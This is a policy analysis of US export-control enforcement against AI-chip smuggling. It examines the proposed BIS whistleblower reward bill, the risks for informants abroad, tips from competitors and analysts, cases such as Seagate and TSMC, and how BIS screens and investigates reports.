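| The same 27 servers, settled for $2 million | $15.2 million | $2 million | $200,000 | $600,000 |
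| The same 27 servers, sold by a foreign shell company with no assets that BIS can reach | $15.2 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The whole alleged scheme, $300 million | $600 million | $600 million | $60 million | $180 million |

The bottom row is a theoretical maximum. According to IAPS, the median yearly total of civil and criminal export penalties since 2011 is $29 million, though one year's total exceeded $1 billion. The maximum could also rise, because the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44 to 0 for a separate bill to increase civil penalties, which would lead to larger awards. The vote took place on the same day the committee approved the whistleblower bill.

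Three people who reported misconduct at the brokerage Merrill Lynch shared an SEC award of $83 million. This was 20 percent of a $415 million settlement, in the middle of the range for such awards. The SEC made the award two years after the settlement, as Grunewald recounts.

The U.S. Senate text provides only that the Secretary "may" pay, so an informant who met every condition could still receive nothing. Kean's draft uses "shall" instead. The Senate text also sets no deadline for award decisions and no procedure for appealing a refusal. But it requires a first review of each report within 60 days and an update to the informant every 90 days (Warner's office gave the update interval as 30 days). Grunewald warns that long delays have weakened other whistleblower programmes, because few insiders will risk their careers if the outcome may stay uncertain for a decade.

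The bill that the Senate passed sets no minimum fine for an award, but Kean's draft requires a penalty above $1 million, as did an earlier version described in an IAPS brief. Because fines are capped at twice the transaction value, that threshold would rule out any case worth $500,000 or less. A person who reported one server at the Lui price would get nothing under Kean's draft and up to $169,200 under the Senate bill. The threshold would spare BIS many small claims, but it would also remove the reward for reporting a reseller that moves one server at a time.

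The Senate's text is inconsistent about forfeiture, in which the government permanently takes property connected with a violation. The clause that sets up the programme describes rewards for information that leads to fines or forfeitures, but the clauses on who can receive an award, and how much, mention only fines.

If a tip leads agents to seize $7.6 million of servers in a warehouse near Los Angeles airport, and the government keeps them, the informant gets no award unless BIS also fines someone for the attempt, even though the tip stopped the diversion. Kean's draft has a similar gap. It counts a forfeiture only if the proceeds go into the fund that pays awards, but it provides only for fines to go into that fund.

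The largest chip cases so far are criminal prosecutions. A prison sentence produces no money to share with an informant, and it is unclear whether a criminal fine would. The new fund would receive fines that the Commerce Secretary collects in cases the Secretary brings, but the Justice Department brings criminal cases. For this reason, IAPS read the earlier version as possibly excluding criminal penalties. However, the Senate's text also amends the law on the Crime Victims Fund, which receives most federal criminal fines, apparently so that some could go to the whistleblower fund instead. An informant in a case like Lui's would have a much firmer claim if BIS also imposed a civil fine.

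### The fund that pays

Awards would come from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund at the Treasury. The fund would receive the whole fine from any case that started because of a whistleblower's information or depended on it. In the 27-server example, $10.64 million would remain after the largest possible award. BIS could use it to review and investigate reports, train staff in confidentiality and run the reporting website. Once it had paid all outstanding awards, it could also spend the money on export enforcement in general.

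At the end of each year, the fund's surplus would go to the Treasury, except for the estimated amount BIS still owed whistleblowers. Kean's draft would let the fund keep at least $100 million.

IAPS worries that spending the money on general enforcement would give BIS a financial reason to pursue unjust penalties. It recommends restricting the money to awards and the programme's core work. The Senate's text still allows spending on general enforcement.

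Supporters expect the programme to pay for itself. IAPS points out that one penalty in a smuggling case worth over $100 million could have exceeded BIS's 2025 budget of $191 million. Grunewald adds that the penalties BIS already collects, a median of $13 million a year since 1996, could establish the fund within a year or two.

That second argument does not match the bill the Senate passed. Only fines from whistleblower cases would go into the fund, not BIS's ordinary penalties, so it would stay empty until the first fine from such a case was paid, which could take years. Until then, BIS would have to cover the programme's costs from its own budget, and the programme would compete for money with the investigations it is meant to support. It may well pay for itself eventually.

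### When the violator's money is out of reach

Much chip smuggling runs through small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. BIS can fine a reseller that has no office or assets in the United States, but it may need help from the reseller's government to collect. Getting that help requires diplomacy, and the other government may have different priorities. Even with that help, a small company may not have $15 million, and a shell company created for one shipment may have nothing. BIS can still put the reseller on the Entity List, which could end its trade in American chips but would not raise any money to reward the employee who reported it.

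Grunewald calls this the most notable drawback of the proposal, and the hardest to predict. But many other companies in the supply chain can pay fines. The large server builders and distributors are typically based in the United States. Foreign companies often have American assets or customers, or depend on the US financial system, as TSMC does. BIS already collects fines from both domestic and foreign companies. Lui's company was also in the United States, in California.

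The reply is sound but incomplete, because a company must be liable as well as wealthy. A manufacturer deceived by a forged end-user statement may owe nothing. By Grunewald's own account, BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that the company knew of the violation.

An insider at a foreign reseller would therefore have the best chance of a reward with evidence about someone further up the supply chain, such as a message from an American sales representative acknowledging that the servers are going to Shenzhen. A photograph of the crates leaving Kuala Lumpur might reveal more about the diversion but earn no reward. The bill would give employees of American companies the strongest incentive to report, and give the people in Asia who see the goods move a much weaker one.

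### Protection at work

An employer could not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, harass or otherwise discriminate against a whistleblower for lawfully reporting a violation to the employer, BIS or another law-enforcement agency. The ban would also protect people who testify or help with an investigation, but not anyone who knowingly gave BIS false information.

A whistleblower who suffered retaliation could sue in a US district court. The deadline would be six years after the retaliation, or three years after the person learned the key facts, with an outer limit of ten years. Someone who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and legal costs. An employee who earned $90,000 a year and was out of work for two years would receive $360,000 in back pay, plus interest. This remedy doesn't depend on BIS collecting a fine, or even finding a violation,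 so for many people it may be worth more than the chance of an award.

The Senate's wording leaves a gap for people who tell only their employer. The ban mentions internal reports, but it protects "whistleblowers", whom the bill defines as people who have given information to the Commerce Secretary. An employee fired after complaining internally but before contacting BIS might have no claim. The Supreme Court reached that result in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) under similar wording in the Dodd-Frank Act, the law that created the SEC programme.

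Under the Senate's current text, an employee who plans to complain to a manager would be safer writing to BIS first. Kean's draft would close this gap by protecting people who report internally, whether or not they ever go to BIS. It would also forbid employers to stop anyone from contacting the Commerce Department about a possible violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

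### Who could learn the informant's name

A person could report anonymously, directly or through a lawyer, but BIS could require a name before paying an award. Commerce officials could not disclose information that could reasonably be expected to reveal the person's identity, and the Freedom of Information Act would not apply to that information.

The government would still have to reveal the informant's name if the law required disclosure to the accused company in a public proceeding. Prosecutors could also present identifying evidence to a grand jury, or share it with potential witnesses and defendants during a criminal investigation. An informant whose documents are enough to prove the case is more likely to stay unnamed than one who is the only witness to a conversation.

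The Secretary could also share identifying information with other agencies, including foreign police, after deciding that this was necessary to enforce the controls. American agencies would have to follow the same confidentiality rules as Commerce, while foreign police would only have to give whatever assurances the Secretary considered appropriate. The bill does not require BIS to ask the informant first or to tell them afterwards.

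BIS would sometimes have good reason to share an informant's identity with foreign police. Singapore's police, for example, can question a director and seize a company's records, and they may need to speak to the person who saw the invoice. But an informant in another country cannot know how far the Secretary's assurances will bind a local officer, and the United States would have little power to punish a leak there.

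### An employee of a Malaysian reseller

A logistics clerk at a reseller in Kuala Lumpur who has the booking that sent 16 servers on to Shenzhen would count as a whistleblower, and the booking would be original information if BIS did not already have it. At the Lui price, the servers are worth about $4.5 million, so the maximum fine would be about $9 million, and a fine of that size would bring an award of $0.9 million to $2.7 million. If the reseller is the only violator and keeps its money in Malaysia, the award would probably be zero.

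The protection against retaliation would probably be of little use as well. The bill forbids any "employer" to retaliate, without defining the word or stating that the ban applies abroad. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. In *Liu v. Siemens* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to apply Dodd-Frank's retaliation ban to a Taiwanese compliance officer who had worked for Siemens in China. The bill expressly includes foreigners as whistleblowers, and the clerk could argue that Congress therefore meant to protect them, but including them makes them eligible for awards and does not necessarily regulate their employers. Even if an American court ruled for the clerk, it would struggle to make a Malaysian company reinstate them.

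The clerk's position would be much better if the employer were the Malaysian subsidiary of an American server builder. The parent would have assets that BIS could reach and a reputation to protect, and it might be liable if its own staff knew where the servers were going. The retaliation claim would still be uncertain, because *Liu* also involved a subsidiary of a large multinational.

Local law adds risks that the bill cannot remove. Malaysia's Whistleblower Protection Act 2010 protects people who disclose wrongdoing to Malaysian enforcement agencies, but a report to BIS appears to fall outside it. The clerk could also tell Malaysian customs about the missing export permit and might have some protection at home, but the employer could still sue over copied documents or a broken confidentiality clause. The bill bans retaliation only for "lawful" acts, without specifying whether that includes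 acts that are legal in the United States but illegal in Malaysia.

An employee in China would be in far more danger. Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids people and organisations in the country to give data stored there to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. China's counter-espionage law, widened in 2023, covers documents and data that concern national security.

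The Office of Senator Mark Warner cites reports that smuggled chips have reached military research institutions. An employee who sent BIS an invoice naming one of those institutions could be accused of spying, and a payment from the US government would make the accusation harder to rebut. The bill's confidentiality rules would not bind a Chinese investigator who found the message on the employee's phone. A Malaysian clerk who travels to China for work, or has family there, may share some of this risk.

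For someone in either country, anonymity is probably the best protection available, and claiming an award may mean giving it up. The clerk could send the booking to BIS through an American lawyer and withhold their name until there was a fine to share. If BIS never collected one, the clerk would have lost nothing by staying anonymous, though investigators would have found it harder to ask follow-up questions.

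### Letting informants sue

Instead of a reward programme, or alongside one, Congress could let informants sue smugglers on the government's behalf and keep part of what the court awards. The False Claims Act already allows these *qui tam* suits in fraud cases. In 2022, they accounted for about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered under the Act, according to Grunewald. The Act seldom applies to chip smuggling, so Congress would have to authorise qui tam suits specifically for export violations.

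The main advantage of a qui tam suit is that an informant could go to court without waiting for BIS. Under the Senate's bill, if BIS shelves a good report, there is no fine and so no award. The option to sue would have mattered in 2025 if, as anonymous insiders allege, political appointees were holding up investigations into Nvidia chips.

This independence would have drawbacks for the informant, who would need a lawyer willing to take the case and would often have to accept being named once it became public. Private plaintiffs also lack BIS's access to export filings and its contacts with foreign governments, and they would have just as much trouble as BIS collecting from a shell company in Kuala Lumpur.

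Qui tam suits may also be unconstitutional. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled against the False Claims Act's version, reasoning that a person who sues for the United States exercises executive power and so must be properly appointed under the Constitution. When Grunewald wrote in June 2025, the case was before the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals, and the US government had urged it to overturn the ruling. If the ruling stands, Congress would find it harder to authorise qui tam suits over chip exports. The Senate's reward programme does not raise this problem, because government officials would decide whether to bring each case and the informant would only supply evidence.

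## Reports from competitors, suppliers and outside analysts

Companies could not claim an award under the Senate's bill, so a distributor that loses business to a smuggler needs some other reason to report the smuggler. Winning the business back may be enough. BIS also promises to take a company's tips into account if it later breaks the rules itself. Outside analysts have other reasons, such as selling research or betting against a company's shares.

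### What a rival can notice

A rival knows the market and can often tell when a sale makes no commercial sense, even though it cannot see a smuggler's emails or bank statements. An insider may never mention this, because someone who has the real shipping documents does not need to explain why the price was odd.

A data centre in Johor that rents out computing power can pay only what it expects to earn back in rent. A buyer with customers in Shanghai may be able to pay more, because Chinese companies have few lawful ways to get the same chips. Suppose servers normally sell for about $282,000, the price in the Lui order, and a little-known Malaysian company pays $400,000 each for 50 of them. A reseller that lost the bidding has reason to wonder where the servers are going. But the winner may have paid extra for fast delivery, or for networking equipment that the reseller did not know about.

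Low prices and early delivery dates are harder to interpret. If a manufacturer quotes six months and a competitor promises two weeks, the competitor may have stock from an improper source, or another customer may have cancelled an order.

The size of an order is easier to check. Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. A data centre with a one-megawatt supply could run at most 98 of them at full power, and fewer once cooling is included. A company that has installed equipment there would know that the site couldn't power an order of 400. The buyer could be extending the site or buying for several sites, so a useful tip would give the site's address and power capacity for an investigator to confirm.

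A customer who goes to another seller after a refusal may be the best lead. Suppose a server builder turns down a Malaysian buyer who won't name the final user, and three weeks later the same buyer takes delivery from a competitor. The first company can give BIS the original enquiry, its own questions and the buyer's answers. BIS can then check whether the buyer told the competitor a different story, which neither seller could do alone.

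A company that reports a competitor usually can't find out whether the competitor had a licence, because BIS keeps licensing information confidential. This matters more now that some H200s can lawfully go to China. The competitor may also have asked the buyer better questions and got honest answers.

Suppliers tend to have firmer evidence than rivals because they know what they sold and to whom. But a server builder that reports that its machines are in Shenzhen may also be reporting its own violation. In that case, its report to BIS is both a tip about the customer and a voluntary self-disclosure.

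### Credit for reporting another company

On 18 April 2023, Matthew Axelrod, then the head of enforcement at BIS, issued a memorandum to encourage companies to report export violations, both their own and those of others. According to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues Policy Memo to Incentivize More Disclosures of Export Violations* (2023), a law firm's summary, BIS would treat a company's deliberate decision not to disclose its own significant violations as a reason for a higher penalty. If a company's tip led to enforcement action against someone else, BIS would count the tip as "exceptional cooperation" in any later case against the company that sent it.

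In *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Remarks* (2023), Axelrod told an audience of exporters and importers that BIS would remember a company's tip even if it later pursued that company for unrelated conduct. He did not want a company to feel "like a chump" for following the rules while a competitor ignored them and kept selling.

The memo mostly publicized a benefit that already existed. BIS's penalty guidelines already mentioned tips that led to action against other parties. The law firm Morrison Foerster quoted that passage in *Department of Commerce Announces Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Program* (2023), although it called the incentives unprecedented. BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), a rule that took effect on 16 September 2024, added a more explicit sentence about disclosing the conduct of others. Both passages were still in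 the guidelines in June 2026, after Axelrod and the administration he served had left office.

A company can't calculate in advance what the credit for a past tip is worth. The 2024 rule removed the percentage reductions that the guidelines had attached to some mitigating factors, because companies had come to see them as entitlements. For example, a distributor's tip might lead to a fine against a rival, and the distributor might later ship $4 million of servers without a licence by mistake. If BIS considers the case non-egregious, the starting point for the penalty is up to $4 million, or up to $2 million if the distributor discloses the mistake itself. BIS could lower that figure further because of the earlier tip, by an amount it decides at the time.

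Companies have a much clearer incentive to disclose their own violations than to report someone else's. BIS halved the penalty for Bosch, the German engineering company, because it disclosed its own violations and cooperated, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Bosch still paid $36 million, which implies that it saved about the same amount.

Companies have other reasons to hesitate. Lew (2024), in *To Report Or Not To Report Others' Export Control Violations*, compares the credit to a rainy-day fund that a company might never use. Preparing a report takes staff time and perhaps outside lawyers. BIS may want to interview employees, and could end up asking about the reporter's own exports. BIS could also refuse the credit if it already knew of the violation, perhaps because the other company had confessed, even though the reporter had no way of knowing that. A later administration could abolish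 the credit altogether.

Morrison Foerster asked how long credits would last and how BIS would keep track of them as its staff changed. It also asked whether companies would send weak allegations to build up credit or to burden a competitor with an investigation. Because a tip must lead to enforcement action to earn credit, companies have less reason to send weak allegations for credit. The requirement does little to stop them from using tips to burden competitors, because an investigation can hurt a competitor even if it ends without a charge.

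The same requirement creates a problem for tips that prevent a violation. If a distributor warns BIS about a suspicious order and the manufacturer cancels it, there may be no one to penalise. The guidelines mention "substantial voluntary efforts" to provide information and give successful tips only as an example, so the distributor could argue that its warning should count, though BIS would not have to agree.

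Reports increased after the memo. Axelrod said that BIS had received a third more tips than in the same period a year earlier, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *BIS Outlines Export Enforcement Priorities*. BIS gave a narrower figure in *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024), reporting nearly 20 percent more industry tips that produced actionable leads in the twelve months after its policy changes than in the twelve months before. It published no counts with that figure, so the rise could be from 50 to 60 or from 500 to 600. New controls on Russia and on chips also gave companies more violations to report in those years, so it is hard to credit the memo with the whole increase.

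### Seagate and the sales its competitors gave up

The day after Axelrod signed the memo, BIS announced a $300 million penalty against Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives. It was the largest penalty BIS had ever imposed without a parallel criminal case. Seagate had kept selling to Huawei after its only two competitors, Western Digital and Toshiba, had stopped.

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. In August 2020 it extended the controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, if the seller knew that Huawei was a party to the transaction. A hard drive from an Asian factory could need a US licence because of the factory's tools. In September 2020 Seagate's finance chief said he saw no particular restriction on shipping to Huawei, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US senator asks hard disk drive manufacturers*. Western Digital stopped shipping in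 the middle of that month and applied for a licence, but was still waiting for an answer the following year.

Over about 13 months, Seagate supplied Huawei, or caused others to supply it, with more than 7.4 million drives worth about $1.1 billion, according to BIS (2023). Seagate extended Huawei more than $1 billion in credit and signed an agreement in March 2021 covering over 5 million drives. The penalty was more than twice BIS's estimate of Seagate's profit from the sales. Seagate admitted the conduct in the settlement.

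Western Digital could have written a fairly good tip without an inside source. It knew that it had lost a large customer because of the rule, that only three companies made the product, and that one of them had publicly said it would continue selling to that customer. It could not have known how many drives Seagate sold or exactly which tools Seagate's factories used, and whether the rule applied depended on the tools.

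No known public record shows that a competitor's complaint started the case. BIS's announcement did not say what prompted the investigation, which began in March 2021. That spring, Senator Roger Wicker, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to all three manufacturers (Senate Commerce Committee, *Wicker Requests Information Regarding New Rule Restricting Huawei and Affiliates*). The competitors may have helped by answering him, but BIS had already opened its investigation. Seagate's public statements could have been enough to prompt an investigation.

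The case is a better example of the unfairness that the memo addressed than of detection. Seagate sold openly to a known customer, and the dispute was about whether the rule covered the drives. A chip smuggler hides the customer, so a rival has to infer the violation from the unusual prices and volumes described above.

### A customs procedure for complaints about competitors

The United States already has a formal system through which companies can accuse each other of importing goods through third countries under false papers. Importers must pay antidumping or countervailing duties on a product when the Commerce Department finds that foreign producers sell it in the US at unfairly low prices or with government subsidies. Some importers evade these duties by, for example, shipping Chinese goods through Thailand and declaring them Thai.

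Before 2016, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had no formal procedure for complaints about evasion of antidumping and countervailing duties and was not required to investigate them, as Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *AD/CVD Enforce Protect Rule Finalized* explains. Under the Enforce and Protect Act, a competing importer, an American manufacturer or another interested party can now file an allegation through an online portal, using the procedure in CBP's *Investigation of Claims of Evasion of Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2024). CBP must investigate if the allegation meets the legal threshold.

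The table sets the procedure beside the treatment of a tip to BIS. The evidence thresholds come from the Act itself.

| Stage | Enforce and Protect Act | Tip to BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to open a case | Within 15 business days, if the information "reasonably suggests" evasion | No deadline, at BIS's discretion |
| Interim measures | Within 90 days of opening, on "reasonable suspicion" | No fixed stage |
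| Final decision | Within 300 days of opening, or 360 in complicated cases, on "substantial evidence" | No deadline |
| Role of the company that complained | A party that can submit evidence and learns the result | A source, with no right to an update |

A competing American manufacturer may be able to show that a Thai factory exports more than its machines could produce and that its imports from China rose at the same time. That may be enough to meet the low threshold for opening a case, after which CBP can demand the factory's production records. If CBP reaches reasonable suspicion by day 90, it can make the importer pay cash deposits on new shipments while the investigation continues.

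CBP has not always kept to the first deadline. Under its regulations, it counted the 15 days only from when it acknowledged an allegation, so it could delay indefinitely. The US Court of International Trade ruled that this was unlawful and that the deadline is mandatory, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CIT Rules Against CBP Regulations on EAPA Investigation Timelines*.

The system finds a good deal of evasion. CBP announced in 2026 that its investigations had identified more than $1 billion in duties owed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Reports More Than $1 Billion in Duties Owed Under EAPA* takes this figure to cover about a year. It was 300 percent above the programme's annual average, which puts the average at roughly $250 million. CBP may not collect all of the duties owed, because an importer with few assets may never pay. Investigators visited production sites in Mexico,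 Thailand, India, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to HSToday's *CBP Uncovers Record $1 Billion in Duty Evasion*. CBP also helps small companies prepare their allegations.

A similar procedure for chips would run into several difficulties. Imported goods arrive at an American port, where a named importer owes the duty and CBP can hold the next shipment. A diverted server has already left the country, and the company that sent it to China may have no presence in the United States. The evidence also lasts longer in a customs case. An inspector can usually check months later whether a factory in Thailand is able to make the goods. A server can be moved from a data centre in Johor to Shenzhen within days, so an empty rack does not establish where the server was six months earlier.

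Delay also does more harm in a chip case. CBP can bill an importer for unpaid duties after a 300-day investigation and recover most of what the government lost, but a fine does not recover a server that a Chinese company has been using to train models all that time.

CBP also designed its process to be open. Both sides take part, and their representatives can now apply to see confidential business information under a protective order. BIS would not want to tell a suspected smuggler which shipment it was watching. But it could still borrow the parts that are easiest to adopt, a deadline for deciding whether to investigate and a duty to tell the complainant what it decided. The Senate's whistleblower bill would do something similar for individuals, but not for a company that lost a bid.

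### How a teardown led to TSMC

TechInsights, a Canadian research company, buys electronic products, takes them apart and sells its findings. In 2024 it opened an Ascend 910B, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC was not supposed to be making advanced chips for Huawei, because the August 2020 rule enforced against Seagate also covered TSMC's products. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

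TechInsights told TSMC about its findings before publishing them, and by October 2024 TSMC had notified the US Commerce Department. TSMC also stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a chip matching the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List.

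TechInsights found a TSMC die in a Huawei product, but this alone did not prove a violation. TSMC had lawfully made an earlier Ascend chip for Huawei before the rule took effect, and Huawei was known to have stockpiled parts, so the die could have been an old one. The teardown also could not show who had ordered the die. TSMC linked it to Sophgo by comparing it with the designs that its customers had sent. The conclusion that Sophgo had ordered the dies on Huawei's behalf was a further inference, which depended on what happened to them after they left TSMC.

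By then most of the diversion had already happened. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government officials in March 2025 when he reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had them all. The estimate in Grunewald's paper is higher, at more than 2.9 million. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for at most 1.45 million processors.

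The discovery came late partly because an analyst can take a processor apart only after it has gone on sale and a buyer has agreed to part with one. TSMC had the design files from the start and could have compared Sophgo's order with Huawei's known products before making anything. A supplier that checks its orders this way can stop a diversion before it happens.

Teardowns are also less useful against the smuggling of Nvidia servers. Opening an H100 doesn't show how it reached China, and its maker is already known. A photograph of the server's serial number would help more.

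### Tenders and trade records

Other analysts work from records without examining the hardware. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used procurement and trade records in a 2026 study. Chinese universities and state bodies often publish notices of what they want to buy and who won the contract. Companies also sell databases of shipment records from countries that release them.

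A tender for eight H100s shows that a Chinese institution wanted the chips, and an award notice, if there is one, shows that a seller promised to supply them. Neither document proves that the chips were delivered or that the sale was illegal. Reuters reviewed hundreds of tenders in 2024 and reported that ten Chinese entities had obtained restricted Nvidia chips in servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte after the United States tightened its controls in late 2023. Nvidia replied that the tenders specified products that had been widely available before the restrictions. A reseller in China could have been selling old stock. To rule that out, an investigator would need the serial numbers and the dates the servers left the factory.

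Trade records show that goods moved, but often describe them too vaguely to identify the chips inside. The customs category for servers includes ordinary office machines as well as AI systems, though price can help separate them. If a shipment from Malaysia to Hong Kong contains 20 units with a total declared value of $5.6 million, each is declared at $280,000, which is close to the price of an eight-chip H100 server and far above that of an ordinary one. An analyst can infer from the price that these are AI servers, but has not confirmed it. This search would also miss a smuggler who declares the servers as cheap electronic components.

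Tender records and shipment records are more useful together. If the company that won a Chinese university's tender for eight H100s also appears as the consignee of one very expensive server a month later, BIS has a name, a date and a shipment to investigate. It would still have to establish that the shipped server was the one supplied under the tender.

### A short seller's report

On 27 August 2024, Hindenburg Research published a report on Super Micro. Hindenburg was a short seller, meaning it borrowed shares in a company, sold them, and made money if it could buy them back at a lower price. It disclosed that it had bet against Super Micro's shares, so it stood to profit if readers believed the report.

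Most of Hindenburg's report on Super Micro was about accounting and business dealings with relatives of the chief executive. The section on exports was about Russia, not China. Hindenburg reviewed more than 45,000 import and export transactions and found that shipments of Super Micro products to Russia had roughly tripled since the invasion of Ukraine. About two-thirds of those shipments fell into categories that the US government considers a priority because the Russian military could use the products.

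Hindenburg observed the shipments in trade data and inferred that Super Micro had apparently broken US export bans. The inference is much weaker than the observation, because a distributor in Turkey or Hong Kong can resell a Super Micro part to a Russian buyer without telling the manufacturer, and the customs record will still show the Super Micro brand. To show that Super Micro was responsible, an investigator would need evidence of what its staff knew, such as emails about the final customer or repeated warnings that they ignored.

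Super Micro's chief executive said the report contained false or inaccurate statements. The company's auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned that October because it was no longer willing to rely on management's representations. In December a special committee of the board said it had found no evidence of misconduct by management. The later criminal case over Super Micro servers and China doesn't show whether Hindenburg was right about Russia, because it involves different sales and evidence.

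Short sellers make money by publishing their allegations, which can hamper an investigation. BIS can watch a suspected shipment after a confidential tip, but once the allegation is public, the people involved can delete messages and close their shell companies. Publication does let customers, auditors and journalists test the claims. An analyst could give BIS the transaction records first and agree on a later date for publication, though a short seller would risk another fund publishing before then.

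## How the US export-control agency screens and investigates a report

BIS does not have to investigate a tip, whoever sends it. An invented example shows what it can do with one. A technician at a data centre in Johor tells BIS that 40 AI servers declared for the site never arrived. The technician names the American manufacturer and gives a purchase-order number and a phone number. The manufacturer shipped the servers in September 2026 to an independent Malaysian company. At the price in the Lui order, they would be worth about $11.3 million.

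The technician knows first-hand only that the servers are not in the building. BIS would need other records to check the rest of the tip.

| Part of the report | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An American company exported 40 controlled servers | The export filing and the manufacturer's list of serial numbers | A cancelled order, or a filing for ordinary office servers |
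| The paperwork named this data centre | The end-user statement | An end-user statement that names another site |
| The servers never arrived | No entry in the site's delivery log, and an inspector who cannot find the serial numbers | The same serial numbers in another hall, or in a warehouse awaiting installation |
| They went to China | An onward air waybill, or a repair request from Shenzhen | Delivery records that place all 40 elsewhere in Malaysia |
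| Someone needed a licence and did not have one | BIS's licence records and the buyer's ownership records | A licence, or an exemption that fits the buyer |
| The manufacturer knew | Emails about the real customer, or warnings that staff ignored | Evidence that staff asked sensible questions and got convincing lies |

### Deciding whether to open a case

The tip goes to Export Enforcement, the part of BIS that enforces export controls. Special agents in its Office of Export Enforcement run investigations. Analysts in its Office of Enforcement Analysis search shipping data, choose which exports to inspect and keep a watch list of questionable companies.

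BIS first has to find out what it already knows about the Malaysian buyer, its owners and the address in Johor. There may be an earlier tip, a refused licence or another large order for the same building. BIS keeps leads, cases and inspection results in a case-management system called IMS-R. It keeps licence applications in a separate system and background reports on foreign companies on a classified website, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. GAO was mainly concerned that other departments could not easily access these records when reviewing licences, but BIS officials acknowledged that no single system held everything the reviewers needed.

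Licence records would not help much with these 40 servers, which left before the rule of 19 November 2026 extended the licence requirement to Malaysia.

If the tip looks worth pursuing, BIS records it as a lead, a preliminary investigation to establish whether anyone may have broken the rules and whether to open a criminal or administrative case (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement*, 2026).

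A tip can stall at this point without anyone rejecting it. The technician may stop answering the phone. A second tip about the same building may spell the buyer's name differently, so nobody connects the two. Or an agent may not get to the lead for some time because of other work. Agents had an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads each, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* (2025).

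### Asking the seller, the shipper and the bank

An agent can learn a lot without leaving the United States. The EAR require exporters to keep records for five years and produce them when BIS asks, and BIS can subpoena a company that refuses. The manufacturer's file should contain the purchase order, the end-user statement, the 40 serial numbers and the freight forwarder's name. The agent can tell from these whether the servers were meant for the technician's building or another ten miles away.

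The agent may not want to start with the manufacturer, in case someone there took part in the scheme. BIS can read the export filing without alerting anyone. The filing lists the exporter, the consignee, the declared destination, and the quantity and value of the goods. It does not list a server's serial number, so the agent has to match the filing to the order by date, quantity and price.

The agent also needs an official determination that the servers were subject to controls on the day they left. These determinations come from Export Administration, the licensing side of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In its 2026 budget request, BIS counted 33 technical staff doing this work for about 150 criminal investigators. The same staff may also have to testify in court. A server with a well-known Nvidia chip should be easy to classify, but the request goes into the same queue as all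 the others.

Bank records can show whether someone else funded the Malaysian buyer. Dollar payments usually pass through a US bank, even when both companies are in Asia, and American banks report suspicious transactions to FinCEN. If a Hong Kong trading company paid the buyer $14 million in the week the servers arrived, the agent would have good reason to suspect a resale. If the money came from a lender that finances data centres, an innocent explanation would be more likely.

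To get a search warrant or a grand-jury subpoena, the agent has to persuade a federal prosecutor to join the case. A prosecutor busy with other work may not yet be interested in a case with one witness and no sign of where the servers went.

### The visit to Johor

BIS uses an end-use check to establish whether the servers are in the building today, which none of these records can show. An analyst in the Office of Enforcement Analysis proposes the check and, once it is approved, notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, a BIS official stationed abroad, then makes the visit. Where no officer covers the country, special agents can fly out from the United States. BIS has an officer in Singapore, across the strait from Johor, but a visit would still depend on Malaysia's cooperation.

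The officer would ask to see the 40 servers and compare them with the manufacturer's list. The result is one of three ratings:

- *Favourable*: the user has the goods and is complying with the rules.
- *Unfavourable*: there are signs of a violation, such as missing goods.
- *Unverified*: the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused entry or the officer could not find it.

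Inspectors would be justified in giving an unfavourable rating if they found the server hall empty. If they were locked out, they would give an unverified rating, which is a reason for suspicion but not evidence of diversion.

The analyst has five days to enter an unfavourable or unverified result in IMS-R, and a supervisor decides the final rating. The analyst should then add the company to the watch list. An unfavourable rating also requires a lead, if there isn't one already. After an unverified rating, the analyst can nominate the company for the Unverified List, a public list of foreign companies that BIS could not confirm as legitimate.

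The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, up from about 1,440 the year before. All but 54 came after the goods had shipped. Officers stationed abroad did about 88 percent of all the checks. BIS had 12 of these officers in 2025, so each averaged roughly 135 checks, or between two and three a week, across all kinds of controlled products.

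### Failed inspections that nobody followed up

The Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published two audits of these checks in 2026. The May audit covered exports that might have reached Russia or Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Auditors reviewed 157 of the 676 checks on record, including every one with a bad result, and interviewed the eight analysts who selected the checks.

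Nobody had opened a lead in seven (18 percent) of the 38 checks where officers had found signs of a violation. BIS officials agreed that the analysts should have done so, and attributed the failure to "alternate actions taken or lack of oversight". An officer could therefore report an empty server hall in Johor without an investigation following. The risk is probably smaller when an inspection starts with a tip, because BIS may have opened a lead before the inspection.

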